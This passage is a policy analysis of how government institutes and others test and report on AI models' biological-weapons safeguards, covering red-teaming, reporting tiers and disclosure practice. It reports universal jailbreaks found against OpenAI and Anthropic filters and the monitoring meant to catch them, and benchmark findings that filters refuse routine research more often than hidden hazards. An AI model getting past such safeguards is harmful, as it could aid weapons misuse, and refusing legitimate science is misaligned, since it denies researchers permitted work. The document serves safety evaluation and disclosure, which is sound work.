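UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in its biological safeguards. Some led OpenAI to change its products, and others led it to correct how it enforced its policies. OpenAI also retrained some of its classifiers and tested its monitoring system against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it exposed mistakes in how OpenAI had configured the parts to work together.

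OpenAI reports that UK AISI judged the full set of safeguards to have become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Outside a test, those warnings would probably have led OpenAI to ban the attacker before the attack worked.

This is encouraging, although UK AISI could still break the safeguards. The testers had information and tools that a real attacker would not have, and OpenAI was not banning their accounts, so their successes overstate how easily an outsider could do the same. But this is reassuring only if OpenAI notices the warnings and acts on them quickly, which UK AISI could not test while the bans were switched off. UK AISI was also not the only tester, and OpenAI says that three testing campaigns totalled more than 5,000 hours, so the improvement was not due to the institute alone.

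Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to detect and block jailbreaks. On Claude Opus 4, they mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after release, and found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic fixed some of these individually. After one discovery, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because a narrow repair would have left similar attacks possible. When it published its account, it was still using another recent finding to make improvements.

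The institutes also questioned Anthropic's reasoning about risk. They pointed out where it might need more evidence for its account of how an attack would happen, and advised it on monitoring a released model and responding quickly to problems. Such advice might be much more useful to a company than another way to break a filter, but outsiders cannot judge it because Anthropic gives no examples.

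CAISI's contribution in biology is harder to identify. Anthropic does not separate the two institutes' findings. OpenAI credits UK AISI with the work on biological safeguards, and the 2025 CAISI findings it describes concern the ordinary computer security of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed those flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The biological safeguards took months of repeated attacks and fixes, perhaps because a classifier has to recognise a dangerous request in any wording without blocking legitimate scientists.

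Neither company says how many weaknesses remained when it released its models, or whether a finding ever delayed a release. The evidence from 2025 suggests that testing improves products that a company has already decided to launch, but without those facts it does not show whether testing also affects decisions about release.

### What the public learns

The public usually learns about these tests from the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on 12 September 2025, about a month after GPT-5's release. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed the posts and directed readers to them. Developers also summarise some outside tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model. The companies acknowledged that government testers had repeatedly broken their safeguards, but a reader who has only the company's summary cannot check whether it left out more serious failures.

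CAISI used to publish some of its own assessments, including one of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. It stopped doing so in June 2026. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* in Hindustan Times, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to halt its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

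Publication had not resumed by early November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, although Congress had started asking about it in August. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released that text either. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

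There is an obvious reason to keep biological details secret, but it is harder to see why the public may not know which agency tests a model, at what stage and for how long, since none of this would reveal those details. The secrecy also weakens CAISI. It cannot order a company to do anything, so the prospect of a critical public report was one of its few ways to pressure a company that ignored its advice.

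### UK AISI compared with CAISI

UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. AP puts the budget ratio at about eight to one. The figures may refer to different years, but by either estimate the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends far less on government testing than Britain.

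The British institute has also published more about biology. In May 2024 it reported that several models answered more than 600 expert-written questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with help from models as with the internet alone. This result does not show whether they could carry out the plans in a laboratory.

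The same report says that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that they were becoming harder to find. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. This evidence comes from the testers themselves and fits what OpenAI said about its own safeguards.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may find less, it may concentrate on capabilities and pass its results to other agencies, or the companies may not publish its results. Transformer also reports that CAISI's technical staff is widely considered among the best in Washington, so a shortage of money and people is a more likely explanation than a shortage of skill.

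UK AISI cannot order companies to do anything either. Part of its advantage is its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its findings therefore have a good chance of reaching someone who can act on them.

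### Joint tests and the international network

The American and British institutes planned from the start to work together. Tech Monitor reported that in 2024 the US institute intended to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback jointly with its British partner. The two institutes also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing models.

The US and UK AI safety institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test in November 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cybersecurity, software development and safeguards. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December and also included biology. The institutes warned that their time and resources had been limited and that their results were preliminary. These reports gave the public a description of the tests by the people who ran them, which the company posts of 2025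 did not.

Joint testing saves effort because a developer can prepare one special version of a model for both teams. Two teams are also less likely to make the same mistake, and Britain's larger staff can make up for some of what CAISI lacks. But joint testing can be little more than work in parallel. NIST says CAISI completed its 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic in partnership with UK AISI, while OpenAI describes CAISI working on computer security and UK AISI on biological misuse.

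A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has held several joint exercises in which institutes run the same tests on the same models to see whether their results match. The first used an open-weight model from Meta, and later ones tested agents and models' performance in different languages.

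Those exercises did not test for help with biological weapons. Ten governments would find it hard to share dangerous questions and answers safely, and some members have no arrangement with a developer to get models without safeguards. The network can still help by agreeing on how to run and report a test. If the British and Japanese institutes use different methods, they may get different results from the same model.

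### Time, money and staff

A developer preparing a launch is unlikely to wait months for a laboratory trial with novices, so an institute that receives a model shortly before release has to rely on question sets, red-teaming and agent tasks. An institute can gain time by starting before a particular launch and continuing afterwards, as UK AISI did during its months of work with OpenAI. This works better for safeguards, which a company can test as prototypes, than for the capabilities of a model still in training.

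CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Meanwhile, the number of companies with testing agreements rose from two to five. If CAISI had spent its whole budget from August 2024 to May 2026 on its roughly 40 evaluations, each would have received a little over $400,000. The budget also has to cover other research, as well as computing power unless another agency lends it. Agents that work for hours on a task can be expensive to test, especially because testers have to repeat each run several times to get a reliable result.

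Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI could use more resources. People with the right skills can earn much more in the private sector, so he wants to recruit them for short "tours of duty". This may be the only realistic way to hire them, but many of the best candidates will come from the companies whose models CAISI tests and will expect to return to them.

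Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill, H.R. 9363, that would give CAISI $20 million a year. By the two ratios above, CAISI would still have only a quarter to a third of the British institute's funding. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI would need.

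### Leadership and independence

CAISI had two directors and an acting director between April and July 2026. The White House forced out the first, Collin Burns, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, took over as acting director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes an official saying that Fall's appointment had always been interim. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

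Burns's removal does more damage than Fall's departure. CAISI needs people who have built frontier models, and most of them have worked for a developer. If a past job with a company the president dislikes is enough to disqualify someone, CAISI will have far fewer qualified candidates for director, and current staff may worry about how their findings will look.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Two former officials later told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect officials closer to the president to have more influence and perhaps more money.

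Britain's experience gives the optimists some support, since UK AISI has close ties to the prime minister and continues to publish. There is good reason to treat CAISI differently, because it has moved closer to the president while publishing nothing under its own name, so outsiders cannot check whether its findings have changed.

CAISI also has no law establishing it. One administration created it, and the next changed its name and mission twice. Obernolte's bill would write it into law, and the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 (see also Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte argues that it is unhealthy for each new administration to create a new agency. Kratsios supports establishing CAISI in law but wants it to concentrate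 on standards, while Obernolte puts more weight on evaluating models. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not by itself prevent a president from choosing a compliant director or ignoring its test results.

### No power to stop a release

Neither institute can block a company from releasing a model. Transformer points out that no company or federal agency has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, so a developer could receive an alarming report from it and release the model anyway. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, did use export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5, but CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on that decision.

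One argument for keeping testers and enforcers apart is that developers hand over unprotected models and internal documents voluntarily, and might share much less with a body that could use them to block a launch. The 2025 work depended on engineers telling government testers where their defences were weakest. Giving CAISI a veto while leaving access voluntary could therefore make its tests worse.

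But the separation works only if someone with the power to act receives the results and has to consider them. Britain has partly achieved this through informal ties, which could weaken when the people involved change. In the United States, the officials who decided about Fable could overlook the government's own test results. A company trying to avoid a similar suspension would have learned more from following White House politics than from improving its score.

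## Deciding which test results can be shared, and with whom

The people who need test results include engineers who can repair a filter, officials who can press a company to delay a release, and scientists who can spot a mistake in the test. But a detailed report of a biological test could help an attacker, and nobody can recall a document once it has spread. Evaluators can reduce this risk by dividing a report into parts and choosing who receives each one.

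### What each part of a report reveals

| Part of the report | What an attacker could gain | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who might attack, how, and where AI would help) | Which routes experts fear most, and which steps they think are hardest | Whether the test measures something that matters |
| Test questions | Expert knowledge, especially if the correct answers are included | Whether the questions are relevant, difficult and free of errors |
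| Methods | Ways to get better performance from a model | Whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether scores are comparable |
| Scores | Which model would be most useful | How the model compares with experts and earlier models |
| Model answers | The dangerous information itself | Whether the graders judged the answers correctly |
| Safeguard weaknesses | A way to obtain dangerous answers | How well the safeguards work, and whether a repair succeeded |
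| Conclusions | Little, apart from confirmation that a danger exists | Whether the evidence supports the developer's decision |

It is easiest to justify withholding a model's answers and the weaknesses in its safeguards, because these are the most useful to an attacker and most reviewers can manage with a general description. Sharing scores and conclusions usually carries little risk. There is more disagreement about sharing questions and methods, because reviewers need them to judge a test but attackers might learn from them too.

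Parts of a test result can be more dangerous together than separately. Saying that an unnamed model has a weakness is fairly harmless, and so is listing models with their scores. But someone who knows which model has a weakness and how to exploit it can do so immediately.

Even a report without usable detail might give someone the idea of using AI to cause harm. This is an attention hazard, one of the two risks that the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is meant to limit, along with information hazards. Attention hazards are hard to weigh because nobody can count the people a report has inspired. The worry is most convincing when a report would draw attention to a specific danger that few people have noticed. It is a poor reason to hide the general claim that chatbots might help with biological weapons, which newspapers and AI developers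 have made for years.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Forum is an industry body whose members develop frontier models. It drew up its three reporting tiers in discussions with experts and published them in March 2025, describing them as its members' preliminary thinking. Under its precautionary approach, evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard.

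Tier 1 is for the public and covers the research question, the general field of biology, the type of test, the background of any human participants, the models tested, sample tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. Evaluators should report their methods and results in full if the benchmark is already public. If it is private, they should still give one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. They should also publish overall accuracy, a human comparison if people took part, and the general level of risk before and after safeguards.

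Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which may include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and organisations that help the others share information. These readers may see the complete threat model, detailed methods and a full explanation of what the results mean for risk. They may also learn in general terms how the testers enhanced the model, for example by training it further or giving it software tools. The Frontier Model Forum puts the detailed methods of uplift studies in this tier or the private one, although Hong and colleagues published a good deal about how they ran their laboratory trial.

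Tier 3 information goes only to the few parties who need it to reduce the risk. It covers specific weaknesses in a model, the data used to train a model to do better on a biological test, and private test sets. Recipients may include the developer, the company deploying the model, the evaluator and national security agencies. Evaluators may share a weakness more widely after the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Before then, they may tell the trusted network that a weakness exists, without naming the model or describing the method.

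Government agencies appear in both restricted tiers, so an agency is not entitled to everything just because it is part of government. An agency preparing vaccines might need the threat model but not a method of defeating a filter. The brief does not list model answers separately. Harmless answers could accompany a sample task, but dangerous ones would presumably belong in Tier 3.

### Why the tier can depend on the result

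The Forum marks eight of the 18 items in the three tiers as results-dependent. These include the names of the models tested and the main findings, both of which are normally public. If a test confirmed a new biological threat, even a short summary might be too dangerous to publish. Evaluators might also withhold a model's name if the test had exposed a serious weakness that nobody had fixed.

Some experts consulted by the Forum want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous capability. Such a report is less likely to contain dangerous information, and readers need more detail to believe it, since a model can fail a test just because the testers did not try hard enough. Publishing a failed test still carries some risk, because a technique that did not work on this year's model might work on the next one. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer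 may publish only a general risk level and keep most of the evidence private.

If a company usually publishes its scores and then stops, readers may guess that the latest result was alarming. An evaluator can reveal less by deciding before the test what the public summary will contain, and keeping to that format unless the result is exceptional.

To see how the tiers work, suppose a government wanted to stop beginners from making blue cheese at home. A company tests its model, Juniper, with 50 private questions about batches that went wrong. Juniper answers 70% of them correctly, compared with 55% for professional cheesemakers. The testers also find a way of asking for help that gets past Juniper's filter.

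The public report would name Juniper and say that the company had tested its ability to solve cheesemaking problems. It would give both scores, the cheesemakers' experience, the company's overall risk rating, and one question with the name of the mould blacked out. It would warn that answering questions is not the same as making cheese. The trusted network would get the full threat model, which concerns a home cook who usually fails at the ripening stage, and a detailed account of how the testers wrote and graded the questions. The method that defeats the filter would go only to the company and perhaps the agency responsible for cheese. The 50 questions would stay within a similarly small group.

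The company might share different things if the result were different. If Juniper had scored 10%, the company might claim that the model could not help a beginner, and outsiders would have good reason to ask for more evidence of how hard the testers had tried. If Juniper had invented an easy method unknown to any cheesemaker, the company might not publish even its main finding. After repairing the filter, the company could tell more people how the old method of getting past it had worked, but it should first check that the method does not also work on competitors' models.

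The Forum reports that experts disagreed about how much detail to publish on enhancing a model. Many wanted the details to be public, because a score means little unless readers know how much effort went into getting it. Others thought the details could help people misuse models. As a compromise, the brief suggests that evaluators publish the number of hours they spent and their general approach, such as the use of software tools. Its reasons for keeping training data private include commercial concerns as well as misuse, so a company that follows the brief and withholds this data is not necessarily withholding something dangerous.

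### What outsiders lose, and how STREAM could help

Even when withholding details is justified, it prevents outsiders from checking the developer's claim. They cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limited ability, its safeguards or a bad test. This can lead officials to worry too much or too little.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with other industries in which companies controlled the evidence about their own products. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured data about the heart risks of Vioxx for five years. The paper does not accuse AI developers of anything similar, but the examples show why a company's assurance is weak evidence if nobody else can examine the basis for it.

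STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover six subjects: the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to perform, how well the model did, what they compared its results with, and what the developer concluded. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and none otherwise.

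Some criteria require the developer to report simple facts, such as the number of questions and the exact model version. Others require it to explain its reasoning. For example, a developer should say which score would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether it chose that score before seeing the results. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on an easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower probably lacks expert laboratory skill, because practical work is harder than the test. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so more testing is needed.

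Under STREAM, a developer should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before the model's release and whether they disagreed about them. Disclosing this carries almost no biological risk and could reveal whether the company rushed its decision.

STREAM allows developers to withhold hazardous details from their public reports. A developer does not lose points for this if it gives the details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and its report includes a statement from that organisation covering them. Readers still have to trust the organisation, but they no longer have to rely only on the company selling the model. A useful statement would explain what the organisation examined and whether it agreed with the conclusion. Confirming only that it had seen the details would establish very little. The arrangement needs an institute that is free to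 speak publicly, so CAISI's silence since June 2026 makes it harder in the United States.

The STREAM standard fits fairly well with the Forum's tiers. Both call for a partly hidden sample question and a general account of the threat. They differ most over methods for getting the best performance from a model. Under STREAM, these should be in the public report unless an outside body vouches for them, while the Forum generally keeps them within the trusted network.

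STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A company could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test of a dangerous model. The standard also covers only benchmarks, so a developer could follow it and still say very little about its red-teaming or its trials with people.

### How three developers' reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three model reports with the STREAM standard, which all three researchers had helped write. The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of their time. Before finalising their assessments, the researchers sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

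Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria, apparently treating some of the 28 as alternatives. At least one report fully or partly met each of 16 criteria, and none met the other seven. The reporting on any individual test met far fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory procedures and eight of 22 for another set of biological questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was five of 19.

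The companies often left out different details. For example, all three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind gave the statistical uncertainty of its score, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human comparison. Since at least one company published each detail, it is hard to argue that publishing either would be dangerous.

These omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models on chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, they found that the model beat the experts on three tests and might have matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test, but it still shows the model's ability much better than a comparison with older Gemini models.

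The form of a test can affect whether its results show progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which a model must identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would have missed this improvement. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it after OpenAI's report.

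None of the reports included a sample question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Security concerns may explain the first two omissions, but developers could still publish a question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in its earlier study of GPT-4. A redacted example would have helped readers of Anthropic's report, which described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing whether they tested recall of facts or ability to plan.

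The third omission is harder to justify on security grounds. A company can say, without revealing anything about biology, that a certain combination of scores would have led it to choose a higher risk level. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may not want to commit to rigid thresholds while the science is uncertain, and suggest that they publish indicative thresholds they can revise.

Three reports from 2025 cannot show how developers report their tests now, especially since Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. But their study weakens the claim that biological secrecy is the main obstacle, because many of the facts missing from the reports were harmless and some were already in the original benchmark papers.

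### Why benchmarks keep most of their questions private

The case for secrecy is stronger for the test questions themselves. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents refuse dangerous biological work without also refusing ordinary research. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tests, adapting 61 routine tasks from published science and inventing 46 scenarios that contain a hidden hazard.

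Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate work more often than it refused the hidden hazards. In most cases, a separate filter run by the company had blocked the request before the model could examine it properly.

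Only two of the 107 tests are public, one of each type. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to the rest, and the only reason they give is that this is "consistent with accepted biosecurity research practice". Publishing all 46 hazardous scenarios could give an attacker examples of requests that work, because several models failed to recognise them as dangerous. Any published test can also end up in training data.

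The 61 routine tasks come from research that anyone can read, so hazard is a weaker reason to hide them. Training on the answers would still be a problem, but the project team could probably release a larger sample and keep the rest for testing. This would be worth doing because the team's criticism of the filters depends on the tasks being legitimate. With only one public example, a biologist outside the project cannot judge whether a 74% refusal rate reflects excessive caution or a badly chosen set of tasks.

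Marshall and colleagues, who created the BioTIER refusal test, offer their data on request to organisations with a record in AI safety research. They withhold some questions even from those organisations. If a model later does much better on the shared questions than on the hidden ones, its developer may have trained on the shared set. A public website tracks how often each model refuses.

That website conflicts somewhat with the Forum's advice not to draw undue attention to models with weak safeguards, but the Forum accepts naming a model that is already public, because outside experts may then be able to help. An attacker could also find a permissive model by trying several. So the website probably does more to push developers to improve than to help attackers, as long as it does not publish the dangerous questions or answers.

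### How Microsoft disclosed a gap in DNA screening

In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign known dangerous proteins so that the software that screens synthetic DNA orders often failed to recognise them. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published the finding on 2 October 2025 in the *Science* paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The two-year interval shows how researchers can disclose a biosecurity weakness while giving others time to fix it.

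Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began the work while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They first approached DNA manufacturers. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names two, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and says the researchers worked directly with senior leaders at both. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the number of companies as four. These companies needed to know most urgently because they had to screen customers' orders and could check the finding against their own systems.

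Horvitz recalls in a Microsoft podcast that, after the first results, he and Wittmann quietly shared their paper with a few trusted contacts, including some in government. At the workshop in October 2023, Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute it. The researchers then brought in people who could help repair the software, including Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening tools. The wider team also included people from other screening companies, the DNA manufacturers and the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

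The team had to decide whom it could safely tell. It reasoned that someone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. In Beal's words, there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This approach sensibly limits the harm from each conversation, because such a person learns little that they could not soon discover. But the ability to repeat the experiment does not show that someone is trustworthy, so the team still needed to choose its contacts carefully.

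Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's computer security staff. Security researchers often report a software flaw privately to the people who can fix it, and publish the details only after a fix is available. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with partners to test the screening systems and develop fixes. The team distributed the fixes to screening providers around the world and delayed publication until many had adopted them.

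Before publishing, the team asked government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts what it should release. Some wanted everything published so that scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted the team to release less. Microsoft calls this a two-year confidential project, but the team posted a preprint in December 2024 with "Process, Results, and Recommendations" in its title, so outsiders learned about the problem in stages, starting well before the *Science* paper.

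The published study was much larger than the first trial. According to heise online's *Study*, the researchers created more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and tested them on four commercial screening systems. They judged the repairs mainly by whether the systems got better at detecting variants likely to keep the original protein's function. This is a better measure than the share of all variants detected, because a redesigned protein that no longer works is much less dangerous. The team reports a large improvement, but it did this work on computers, so it could only predict which variants would function.

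The repair may also need updating as design tools improve. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the early discovery but warned that it is still difficult to predict which newly created proteins will be dangerous. Microsoft's researchers also say they will have to revisit the work.

### How IBBIS controls access to the data

The *Science* paper reports the general finding publicly, and IBBIS controls access to the more sensitive data and computer code. A researcher who wants them must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. An approved researcher then signs an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

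The team sorted the material by hazard, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most important software, so IBBIS can give different approved researchers different parts of it. For example, someone checking a statistical result might not need the tools for repeating the whole experiment. IBBIS can also release material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

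Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for data storage and access permanently. Without lasting funding, a promise to share data on request could fail because nobody has the time or money to answer requests ten years later. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

The system is still not fully independent of the people whose work it lets others check. Tessa Alexanian, an IBBIS employee, co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft paid for the endowment. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has turned away a critic, but letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the project would make that easier to rule out. Access controls also cannot guarantee that an approved researcher will keep the data safe. Discussing similar controls on access to AI models, Marshall and colleagues note that people can share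 their login details and that checking someone's identity does not reveal their intentions.

### What could work for language models

Microsoft's order of disclosure would suit a weakness in a closed model's safeguards. The testers can tell the developer first, wait for a repair, check it and then publish a general account. UK AISI and OpenAI did much the same in 2025. Such a weakness may be easier to repair than one in DNA screening, because one company controls the model and can change it for every user at once.

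Deciding what to share is harder when several companies have the same weakness. Microsoft's team worked with competing DNA manufacturers from the start. Under the Forum's tiers, competing AI developers could learn that some model had a weakness, but would not normally learn how it worked, so their engineers would have trouble checking their own models for it. Testers could reasonably count developers with similar safeguards among those who need the details, and ask them to finish their repairs before anyone publishes.

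For open-weight models, waiting may not lead to a repair. A developer can release a safer version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. If testers shared a weakness after 12 months, as the Forum suggests, people might still be able to exploit it in all of those copies. A delay would help only if someone used the time to strengthen other defences, such as synthesis screening.

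Testers may also find that a model has a dangerous capability, rather than a flaw in its safeguards. The developer can add safeguards or postpone the release, but competitors may soon build equally capable models. Officials responsible for vaccines and DNA screening therefore need to hear about such a result early so they can prepare, even if they never see the model's answers.

Language models also change faster than the data at IBBIS. Marshall and colleagues ran their refusal test on four models in the spring and again in July 2026. For three of the models, the refusal rate on questions they were supposed to refuse had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. A reviewer who repeats a test a few months later may therefore be testing different safeguards under the same product name. To check the original result, the reviewer would need the exact version of the model and its filters, which only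 the developer can provide for a closed model.

Even so, an independent custodian could hold the questions, model answers and detailed methods from a biological evaluation, and let approved scientists examine them. It could also arrange with the developer for these scientists to use the same version of the model as the testers. This would let a much wider group of experts look for mistakes than a private exchange between a company and a government institute does. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the American non-profit NTI, applies the same principle to the tools themselves, to limit misuse while supporting responsible research.

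Testers could also adapt the measure that Microsoft's team used for its repair. They could take an unprotected model as a baseline, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Anthropic's, and have experts identify which of its answers would give real help. They could then publish the percentage of those answers that the safeguards stop, without publishing the answers themselves, and let approved reviewers check the experts' grading.

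## Testing and sharing under government secrecy rules

Evaluators who follow the Frontier Model Forum's tiers can decide who should see a result and can change that decision later. Officials have much less choice about sharing classified information, which the government has formally marked as secret to protect national security, and anyone who leaks it faces penalties. If a biological test draws on such information, the developer may learn that its model failed but not why.

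The general American rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Energy Department regulations still cited in August 2026. Officials may mark information Confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. To see any of it, a person needs a security clearance (an agency's decision that they are eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that particular information. The need must come from helping with a lawful government function. Repairing a commercial chatbot is not obviously one, so an agency would first have to decide that an engineer's repair work serves a government purpose.

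### How secrecy affects each stage of a test

Anyone can write test questions from published biology, but under the order, a person who paraphrases or restates classified material must carry over its markings. A question based on a secret intelligence report is therefore also secret, and only cleared people can write or review it. Officials can also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal a damaging connection that the separate facts do not. For example, a set of 200 questions drawn from journals could become secret if the choice of topics shows which steps officials think an attacker would find hardest.

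The next difficulty is where to run the model. A tester who typed a secret question into a company's ordinary service would send it to computers and logs that uncleared staff can read. The order requires agencies to keep classified information on systems that shut out unauthorised people, so the model usually has to run on a computer approved for secrets. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow for this, though NIST has not said whether any biological test has taken place in such a setting. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic had worked with the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, for over a year on ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. In June 2026 the White House ordered a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and a biological test might be able to use the same computers.

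When tested, a model trained only on public text might still give an answer that matches a government secret. Only a grader with a security clearance could recognise the match, and that grader would confirm the secret by telling an uncleared colleague that the answer was right.

The order covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. That plausibly includes such an answer when a model generates it during a government test, but probably not when the model gives it to an ordinary customer. Officials might therefore have to keep secret an answer that the public could get from the same model.

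Finally, officials must decide what to send back to the developer. The order requires them to mark which parts of a document are classified. If the classified part is small, they should put it in a separate addendum where practicable, so that the rest can circulate. A test report could therefore have an open summary and a secret annex. This works well if the summary gives engineers enough information to act on, which is difficult to achieve.

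### Failing a test without knowing why

Suppose the government worried about home-made blue cheese now tests Juniper with 40 secret questions and tells the company only that Juniper gave too much help on 12 of them. An engineer could make Juniper refuse every question about cheese, which would fix the score but make the model useless to dairies. Or she could guess at the problem and spend a month strengthening the filter on questions about milk, when all 12 failures concerned ripening. If officials told her the failures concerned ripening, she could probably fix the problem in a few days. But they would also reveal that they consider ripening the hardest step, which may be what they want to hide.

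A developer of a real model would have the same trouble, and would probably respond to a vague warning by blocking more biology. Company filters already block too much legitimate work. Vague feedback also makes it harder to improve a safeguard through repeated testing. If the findings had been secret, UK AISI and OpenAI could not have worked together as closely as they did in 2025 unless the engineers had clearances.

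The engineer cannot tell whether the graders made a mistake either. Under the order, people outside an agency may challenge its decision to classify information only if they already have permission to see that information. An uncleared engineer therefore cannot challenge the decision, even though she may be best placed to explain why the secrecy is unnecessary.

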